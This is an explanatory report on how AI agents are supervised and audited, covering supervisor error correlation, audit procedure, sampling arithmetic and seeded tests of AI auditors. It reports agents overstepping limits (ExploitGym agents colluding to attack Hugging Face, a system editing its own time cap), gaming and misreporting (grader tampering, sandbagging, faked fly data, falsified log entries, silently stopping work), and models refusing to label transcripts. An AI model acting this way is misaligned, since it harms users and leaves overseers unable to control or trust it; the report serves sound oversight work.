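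The stronger player in those games is trying to win, unlike an agent that misreads a vague request, so the estimates are probably too pessimistic for honest mistakes. The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that a weaker supervisor's success depends heavily on how the task is set up.

A weaker judge has trouble even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Kim and colleagues used individual models' answers as the answer key for other models, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong, so a supervisor could wrongly block actions that the agent understands better than it does. Kohli describes a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting its scores can't reduce the number of cases needed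 with known right answers by more than half.

A supervisor weaker than the agent may not understand what the agent is doing. One as capable as the agent should follow its work better, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it would also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

The dilemma matters less where checking is easier than doing. For example, it is easier to notice that someone deleted a set of tests than to write a program that passes them. A weaker model may also have knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker models already tuned for the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the stronger model became more accurate than the weaker one, and it improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The experiment tested training rather than live supervision, but it suggests that a developer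 choosing a weaker supervisor should look for knowledge the agent lacks as well as high accuracy.

Many permission decisions don't depend on how capable the models are. Yang and colleagues found that a stronger model doesn't help a supervisor enforce limits that nobody has stated. The agent and the supervisor read the same incomplete request, so both can make the same mistake.

### Making the errors differ

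In the tests by Yang and colleagues, every supervisor came from the same company as its agent, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. The evidence suggests that choosing a supervisor from another company usually helps only a little. On one set of questions, Chen found correlations of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

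Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation, but it had little practical effect. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, under the formula, much of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, which a change of family doesn't necessarily improve.

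Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing the actual agent and supervisor together than by comparing their makers. Such a test normally requires cases with known answers. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues propose giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both, they share an error, which a developer can detect without knowing which claim is true. The method can't detect an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

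Adding another company's model as a second supervisor, with either one able to block, can also stop more acceptable actions. If each wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions, together they could block almost 0.8%. A different model still can't supply a missing rule. Yang and colleagues ran a common procedure with nine models, and the configuration that best separated authorized from out-of-scope actions still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

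The supervisor can also make the same mistake as the agent because the agent talks it into it. Leaving out the agent's explanations, as Claude Code does, prevents this. AI investigators that study an agent afterwards face the same danger. The results from Khullar and colleagues also support judging an action in a separate conversation, even if the same model does the judging. But neither measure removes the misconceptions the supervisor acquired in training, and the supervisor still reads the user's vague request.

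Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers study which failures their backup systems might share and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems fail differently. A fixed rule in code follows this approach. For example, a rule that forbids a command for deleting remote branches applies however the agent interprets an ambiguous instruction such as "clean up". The rule fails for other reasons, such as its author overlooking another command that has the same effect.

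Claude Code's hard blocks are only partly like this. A user who wants to send private data outside the trusted area must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented. But it still has to recognise that the action would leak private data, and it can get that wrong.

The evidence is strongest for giving the supervisor facts from outside the conversation, provided somebody has stated the rules. Once the rules were stated, tool results removed most of the remaining misses in the common procedure, and adding each target's current owner and status reduced the miss rate further, from 2% to 1%. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research also supports this. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, mainly by giving it more context, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half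 of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Looking up who owns a branch can prevent a mistake that the agent and the supervisor would both make by guessing, because the result doesn't depend on how a model reads the request. But if the ownership record wrongly lists a colleague's branch under the user's name, both will treat the branch as the user's to delete.

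## What can an audit find after the agent has finished?

An audit can use information that nobody had when the agent acted. For example, if an agent deletes a colleague's branch because an ownership record was wrong, the colleague will notice the next morning that the branch is missing. Auditors can also spend hours on an action that a supervisor had to judge in seconds. How much they find depends on what evidence the run left and on who or what reviews it.

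### From the record to a new rule

For the deleted branches, an audit would go roughly like this:

1. Secure the records. The auditor copies the transcript, the agent's settings and the repository's own log of deletions before anything overwrites them.
2. Reconstruct what happened. The auditor puts the actions in order and matches each one to its effects, such as which branches the pattern caught and who had been working on them.
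3. Compare it with what the user had permitted. This includes the request, any standing rules and any approvals given along the way. If the request was vague, the auditor can ask the user what they meant.
4. Find the step where the run went wrong. The delete command did the damage, but the mistake may have come earlier, when the agent listed the remote branches and never looked at the local ones.
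5. Correct it. Somebody restores the branches from colleagues' copies and checks whether other runs used the same pattern.
6. Change the rules, so that the next agent has to ask before it deletes a remote branch.

An organisation that knows what an agent did can often fix the weakness that allowed it before knowing why the agent did it. After the July incident in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the evaluations, and could resume most of its testing. Its investigation of why the model had behaved that way came out three weeks later.

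### A right answer from a wrong method

Researchers at the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had switched a small light on and off and recorded how fruit flies moved. They gave the data to an agent, which had to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. The laboratory normally calculates averages for each fly and then averages those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the tolerance the researchers had set, so its work would have passed.

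When the team reviewed the agent's work, they found that it had skipped the step for individual flies. It had picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and used copies of that fly's data in place of all the others'. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose the light makes three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second, an average of 5. An agent that looked only at the second fly would also report 5, but if it had looked only at the first, it would have reported 2. Either way, it would have missed that one fly responded four times as strongly as another. An auditor who checks only the reported 5 will find that it matches the average. The auditor has to look at the procedure to learn whether the agent can be trusted with the next set of flies.

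An agent can also reach an acceptable result by breaking a limit. Passi and Singh describe a test of Sakana AI's automated research system, which let users cap the time for each experiment. When experiments ran over the cap, the system should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the cap. The finished experiment might not show this.

An audit can verify some work from the result alone. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's agents wrote is valid if the proof checker accepts it, however the agents produced it. Most office work can't be verified this way, and neither can a figure such as the average speed of a group of flies.

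Research papers fall in between, because they describe their methods. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI checkers find in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July one of OpenAI's models found 99% of the errors in a set of cases with one error each. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year. These checkers can compare a paper's stated method with its results, but the fly agent handed over only a file of numbers, and a description of its method that left out the shortcut would not have helped.

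### Half an hour of reading for one trivia question

Checking the procedure means reading the transcript, and transcripts are long. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and four others write code, run it, handle files and search the web. Researchers asked it which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer fits on one line, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to produce it. The raw log came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

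Even a patient reader may not find what they need in an agent's records. Passi and Singh say users often can't tell from these records why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint, or why the system treated one agent's reply as authoritative. The evidence is also scattered across plans, tool calls and stored memory. Passi and Singh want builders to design records that people can use, and they warn against delegating the audit to the agent itself.

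### When a model reads first

Developers have mostly handled the reading burden by having a separate model call do the first reading. OpenAI's after-session monitor for its internal coding agents, which the company disclosed in March 2026, works this way. Tarre reports that the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules.

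OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from unusual local set-ups. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The system mostly found agents that were too eager to work around a restriction to reach a goal the user had set, and OpenAI saw no sign of motives beyond the task.

The system flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but like Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions, the comparison leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The model reading the runs was also one of OpenAI's most capable, so it was often judging the work of a copy of itself. OpenAI had several models, including older ones, read each run to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

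By late October 2026, this had grown into the layered system described earlier, which OpenAI also tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation.

As reading gets faster, audits become harder to distinguish from live oversight. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's system took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. A person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

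### Six days at OpenAI

Outside researchers attempted a much larger audit that summer. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a program through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but over the next few days many of them made contact with each other and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

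The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board that the agents had set up for themselves, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's unedited reasoning.

They used these to reconstruct the incident almost hour by hour. About 1,200 agents used the message board, starting on the evening of 8 July. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the runs ended.

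The investigators could also explain much of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score. They mainly wanted clues about how OpenAI's automated grader worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to all of them and because they were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

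These findings call for different repairs, including fixing the benchmark and closing the channel between the agents. Neither of those would address an agent that knowingly crosses a limit, which is a problem with the model. A supervisor that blocked individual actions might have prevented much of the damage, but it would have revealed little about these problems.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also didn't examine how OpenAI had run its own inquiry or what it planned to fix, and they didn't check the claims in the company's separate report.

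OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, so others are paraphrased. The investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

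Companies still largely decide whether anyone outside can audit an incident. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. This gives outsiders more information, but a company's reports on its own models don't replace access to the transcripts.

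Even with good access, the investigators' first account was partly wrong. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring label in the messages referred to a phase in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. If the audit had ended after two days, they probably wouldn't have caught the mistake.

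### How the AI analysts were swayed

Three people couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take more than fifty hours to read. If every transcript were a million tokens long, one person would need over thirty years of full-time work to read them all once.

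The investigators therefore had AI models do most of the analysis. They used model time worth about $400,000, which OpenAI provided free. That comes to about $300 per transcript, although some of the model time went to experiments and the message board. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit twice, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

Wijk and colleagues describe their AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Some of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so shared ways of thinking may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that a transcript with full reasoning contains the agent's case at great length, with no opposing argument.

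Anthropic avoids this problem in its classifier by leaving out the agent's explanations. An auditor who did the same would lose the best evidence of motive. One model could instead judge the actions alone while another reads the reasoning, and people could investigate the cases where the two disagree. This would cost more, and both models could still miss the same problems.

The investigators expect that their analysts made errors they didn't catch, and that the analysts' biases influenced their own impressions. These problems probably don't affect the broad account, because the number of messages and the timing of the attack don't depend on a model's biases, and the investigators read some of the reasoning themselves. Figures that depend on a model sorting thousands of messages are less reliable, such as the estimate that 60% of the board's traffic on the afternoon of 11 July concerned the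 attack. The model sorted one pair of categories so unreliably that the investigators merged them.

### Testing an AI auditor on known cases

Hall and Thompson then measured how well AI auditors do on cases where the answers are already known. The first set of cases was transcripts of agents working on METR's benchmark tasks, in which METR's human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour in 2025. The second was risky actions agents had taken for users outside the laboratory. The auditors were GPT-5 and the small GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

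Hall and Thompson compared the models at the point where each wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable runs. The best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding what a model can do). According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and detection of sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

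Some of these cases were easy. Every auditor flagged one in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with the program that graded its work and wrote in its reasoning that it would now get full marks. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task, and a model that did so unprompted might leave different traces. The auditors were scored against human labels, so an auditor that noticed something the human reviewers had missed would be marked as raising a false alarm.

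As with a supervisor's blocks, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common bad runs are. Here is what a 5% false-alarm rate means for 10,000 runs if the auditor catches 80% of the bad ones:

| Bad runs among 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 2% |

OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. An auditor that caught every bad run and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs were bad. In ordinary use the share of bad runs may be much lower, and then people would spend nearly all their review time on false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where catching almost every case is very important.

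They do think the models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that an auditor's errors can be subtracted from a total even when nobody can say which alarms are wrong. Let *q* be the share of runs that the auditor flags, *c* the share of bad runs it catches and *f* the share of acceptable runs it wrongly flags. The share of runs that are really bad is then

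(*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

If the auditor flags 6% of runs, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones, about 1.3% of runs are bad. This estimate is reliable only if the error rates are accurate for the runs in question. If the auditor wrongly flags 4% of acceptable runs instead of 5%, the estimate doubles to 2.6%. An AI auditor is therefore better at showing that misbehaviour has become much more common than at estimating how often rare misbehaviour occurs.

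Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. An organisation that relies on a model to audit its agents needs to notice such refusals, because it could otherwise mistake an unaudited run for one in which the audit found no problems.

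### Which step went wrong?

An auditor who knows that a run went wrong still has to find the step that caused the failure. The most visible step is often just the last in a chain. The decisive step can be usefully defined as the earliest one that would have made the run succeed if the agent had done it differently. In the case of the branches, that could be when the agent listed the remote ones.

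Models were poor at finding the decisive step in 2025. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, tested models on logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now several generations old. Models' scores for finding errors in research papers rose from 30% to 99% over a similar period, so current models are probably much better at reading transcripts too. But the tasks differ, because an error in a paper can be obviously wrong, while a decisive step may look sensible until something later depends on it.

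A surer method is to change the suspected step and run the agent again. If adding the word "local" to the request prevents the deletion of remote branches every time, the vague request caused it. If the agent still deletes them, the auditor has to look for another cause. Agents can behave differently each time, so the auditor needs to run each version several times, in a copy of the environment where deletions do no harm.

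*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated re-runs to study the most serious case in AISI's July incident, which involved an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In its reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. An auditor with only the original transcript might have attributed the attack to a mistaken belief.

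The re-runs make that explanation look incomplete. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The people in a simulated re-run are not real, so a model that suspects this is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating an attack by such a model as important evidence, because the model had poor grounds for its belief and had acted on the same belief when the people were real.

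### Records the agent cannot rewrite

All of this depends on a complete record, and a transcript alone may not be one. Wijk and colleagues couldn't explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Two batches that started at different times were cut off at the same point, which suggests an outside cause that the agents could not record. To identify such a cause, an auditor needs the logs of the machines and services around the agent. Some of the agents' communication was also missing from the data, because they had used smaller message boards as well as the main one.

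Once Claude Code has condensed the early part of a long conversation, the agent works from the summary. An auditor needs the original to see what the user said and the summary to see what information the agent still had when it acted.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Rein recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system. For the deleted branches, the auditor should therefore get the list of deletions from the server that hosts the repository and compare the agent's account with it. Rein adds that current agents still seem relatively bad at concealment, and that recent incidents have left a great deal of evidence.

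Whether audits can deter misconduct also depends on reliable records. In the standard economic argument, an agent has no incentive to break a rule if the chance of an audit times the penalty is greater than the gain, so rare audits can work if the penalty is large. A developer can make the penalty as large as it likes, because it writes the objective the agent is trained on. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that rare audits can then deter every type of agent in its model, provided the evidence survives and agents can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, a larger penalty doesn't help. The developer has to reduce what an agent gains from breaking the rule instead, for example by giving it credit for stopping when a task is impossible. This result is theoretical and assumes that training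 makes agents respond to penalties as intended. But the ExploitGym case fits the model fairly well, since the agents had impossible tasks and nothing to gain by saying so.

A complete and accurate record can still lack the context an auditor needs to judge it. An outsider couldn't learn from the fly agent's transcript that this laboratory averages each fly separately. A transcript can also lack limits that nobody stated, and most of the limits that agents overstepped in the tests by Yang and colleagues were of this kind. The auditor can ask the user about them, but a user who has lost a week's work may describe them differently than they would have before, so it helps to write the limits down at the start.

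### How far to trust written reasoning

To find out why an agent acted as it did, auditors rely heavily on the reasoning the model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. Most of what Wijk and colleagues established about motives came from this reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors detect more misbehaviour when they read the reasoning than when they see only the actions. It also finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that the leading models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

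Passi and Singh are much more sceptical. They call such reasoning unstable evidence because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They mainly criticise explanations that a model gives after it has finished, which deserve the most suspicion because the model doesn't need them to do the task. Reasoning written during the task is better evidence to the extent that the model needs to write things down to work them out. It can still mislead. Mythos 5, for example, gave invalid grounds for believing it was in a simulation.

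UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On this definition, the system's reasoning is one source of evidence among several. According to the primer, the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

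There are signs that oversight is already degrading. In May, UK AISI used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade, then tracked the relevant properties in new models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's researchers also expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two abilities that make this reasoning less informative, though the researchers call their measures of both imperfect. One is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning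 contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Better text prediction and both kinds of training are ordinary ways of improving a model, so a developer could weaken the written reasoning as evidence without meaning to.

Outside auditors often can't see an agent's reasoning at all. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties access to it and publish four indicators of how informative it is. None of the three companies the paper examines, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publishes all four.

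An auditor can give more weight to reasoning that reveals a bad intention than to reasoning that looks innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of agents that knowingly break a rule write something incriminating, and that 1% of innocent agents write something that looks equally bad. Finding such a passage makes guilt 80 times as likely relative to innocence, and finding none makes it about five times less likely. If models change so that only 30% of guilty agents write something incriminating, such a passage is still strong evidence, with a factor of 30, but a clean transcript lowers the odds of guilt by a factor of only 1.4. Auditors could still trust most of what they found in the reasoning, but they could conclude very little from finding nothing. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research in which monitoring failed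 in this situation, when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

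## How many runs must be checked, and who checks the checker?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a transcript has learned a little about one run, but the organisation using the agent usually wants to know about all its runs, including those nobody has read. How much it can learn from a sample depends on how rare the failures are and how many of them the auditor recognises.

### What a sample can show

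Let *p* be the share of runs that contain a serious failure, and *s* the share of those failures that the auditor recognises on reading them. The chance that *n* randomly chosen runs will reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

Here is roughly how many runs an auditor has to read for a 95% chance of finding one:

| Runs with a serious failure | Perfect auditor | Auditor who recognises 80% |
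|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,000 |

Real rates can be lower still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single responses by the model). At that rate, an auditor would have to read at least 1.5 million completions to have a 95% chance of finding one case. The true rate is higher if the monitoring missed any cases.

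The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when an audit finds nothing. If a perfect auditor checks 1,000 random runs and finds no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate the audit would find nothing 5% of the time. This limit is approximately 3/(*ns*), so it rises to nearly 0.4% for an auditor who recognises 80% of failures and to 0.6% for one who recognises half. An organisation with 100,000 runs a month could therefore check 1,000 of them, find nothing, and still have about 300 serious failures a month.

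In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which agents had unintended internet access, and found three incidents of agents hacking real websites. If each incident took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have had to read about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company noticed the incidents only because events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

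### Reading every run

A model can read far more than 89,000 runs. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. When a model reads every run, sample size no longer matters, and the chance of finding a failure depends on *s*.

The formula treats *s* as the same for every failure. But an auditor that averages 80% may recognise one kind of failure every time and another kind never. Reading every run won't reveal failures of the second kind, and having the same model read them all again probably won't either.

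Human review time is also limited. Suppose a model reads 100,000 runs and flags 1% of them. At ten minutes per run, one person would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to check the 1,000 flagged runs. If the agents produce 100,000 runs every day, the organisation needs about 21 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes is optimistic, because the log for one trivia question can take half an hour to read.

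Reviewers would spend most of this time on false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 runs is bad and the model catches 80% of those, only 8 of the 1,000 flagged runs are bad, so a reviewer finds one about every 21 hours. Bad runs are then rare enough for the reviewer to start overlooking them, as people do with rare targets in visual search.

Anthropic adds a second automated stage between its monitors and its staff. According to the extracts Mowshowitz quotes from the company's August 2026 risk report, this stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest, and researchers then read about 50 runs a week. The filtering reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

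If a filter like this removed 60% of the real failures in the example, it would leave about three of them and five false alarms. People could check those in under an hour and a half instead of 167 hours, but they would never see the other five failures. That may be a good trade if all eight failures have the same cause, since three are enough to reveal it, but not if the five discarded failures are of a kind the filter always removes. Mowshowitz is similarly much less worried about random losses than about predictable ones.

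### Why some runs must be chosen at random

An auditor who can't read everything can start with the runs most likely to be bad. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, although the user may have meant only certain cells. The user's dismay after running it revealed the mistake. An auditor of agents could look for similar signs, such as complaints, mass deletions or repeated errors.

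If a tenth of conversations show a worsening mood, and that doubles the odds of a violation, an auditor who reads only those conversations will find violations nearly twice as fast as one who reads at random. But the auditor will miss the 82% of violations that are in the other conversations.

A better risk signal has the same limitation. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs are bad and a person has time to read 1,000. A random 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a bad run. If the 1,000 riskiest-looking runs include half of the bad ones, the person will see five but learn nothing about the other five, not even that they exist. Having a model review every run doesn't solve this if people read only what it flags, because they still depend on the model to recognize failures.

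Checking a random sample is the only protection against everyone being wrong about what is risky. It also makes it possible to estimate the total number of failures. Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the potentially impactful actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic that involves tools. One failure found in the first group therefore represents about four, while one in the second represents about 500. An estimate based on a single failure in the second group would be very rough, but Anthropic couldn't make one if it never read that traffic. Mowshowitz criticises the company for leaving out some activity because it seems harmless, and argues that every output should have some chance of review.

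People should read some of the randomly selected runs themselves, including the original records. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an Anthropic experiment where several agents stopped doing part of their task while their automated scores stayed normal. Three days later, someone opened the agents' shared notebook and found that they had written down their decision to stop.

Checking a few hundred randomly chosen runs can reveal the failures an AI auditor misses only if they are fairly common. If a person reads 300 runs that the auditor didn't flag and finds nothing, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still be bad. To measure how often the auditor misses rare failures, somebody has to give it runs known to contain them.

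### Measuring what the auditor misses

Airports have done this for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software records a hit and displays a message that the threat was artificial. Otherwise, it records a miss. Supervisors can measure the catch rate during ordinary work, and screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

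The equivalent for agents is a seeded test, which mixes known bad transcripts in with real ones. Someone testing the auditor could take a real run in which the user asked the agent to delete old remote branches, and edit the request so that it mentions only local ones. The transcript then contains a known failure, but the agent's actions are real. If the auditor catches 45 of 50 such cases, the estimate of *s* is 90%, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Even if the auditor catches all 50, its miss rate could still be about 6%.

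A larger test would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show that the test cases resemble real failures. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic, which may contain kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

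Tests also need to cover every stage between the monitor and the person who acts. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of bad runs, the filter keeps 40% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the bad runs they see. Then *s* for the whole system is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 29%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the system would need to check about 104,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, compared with about 37,000 if *s* were the monitor's 80% alone.

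GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also recommends that they report how much of their agents' output they monitor. To measure accurately how often reviewers escalate attacks, companies would need to give them test cases without warning, as airports do with screeners.

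Developers can also replay past incidents, as OpenAI did before restoring access to its long-running model. An incident revealed by a user's complaint is a fairer test than one the auditor discovered, because the auditor will probably catch that one again. Once developers have used an incident to improve the auditor, replaying it mainly tests whether the repair still works.

Testers often include a far higher share of bad cases than occurs in real use, to avoid labeling a huge number of good ones. Sheahan did this to compare OpenAI's models as judges, and found that GPT-5 detected problems better than the older o3 and o1. Such a test can measure *s* efficiently, but it makes the auditor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in real use, where bad runs are rarer.

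Another approach is to have two auditors read the same runs and compare their findings to estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the first auditor finds 40 real failures, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first auditor found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%, so its 40 are presumably about 80% of all the failures, which puts the total at about 50. Together the auditors found 46 different failures, so they probably missed about four.

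This works only if the auditors' errors are independent. Suppose there are 100 failures, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each auditor catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each will find about 50, with about 41 in common. The calculation gives an estimated total of 61, and the auditors have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed two when they had actually missed 41. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, an estimate from two AI auditors is best treated as a minimum.

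The same calculation would put the miss rate of OpenAI's monitor at zero, because the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

### When the checker is not running

All these methods assume that the auditor is reading the runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where that assumption failed, based on Anthropic's disclosure in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

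The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have shown something was wrong. Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its previous risk report, which it published in February 2026 while the gap was still open.

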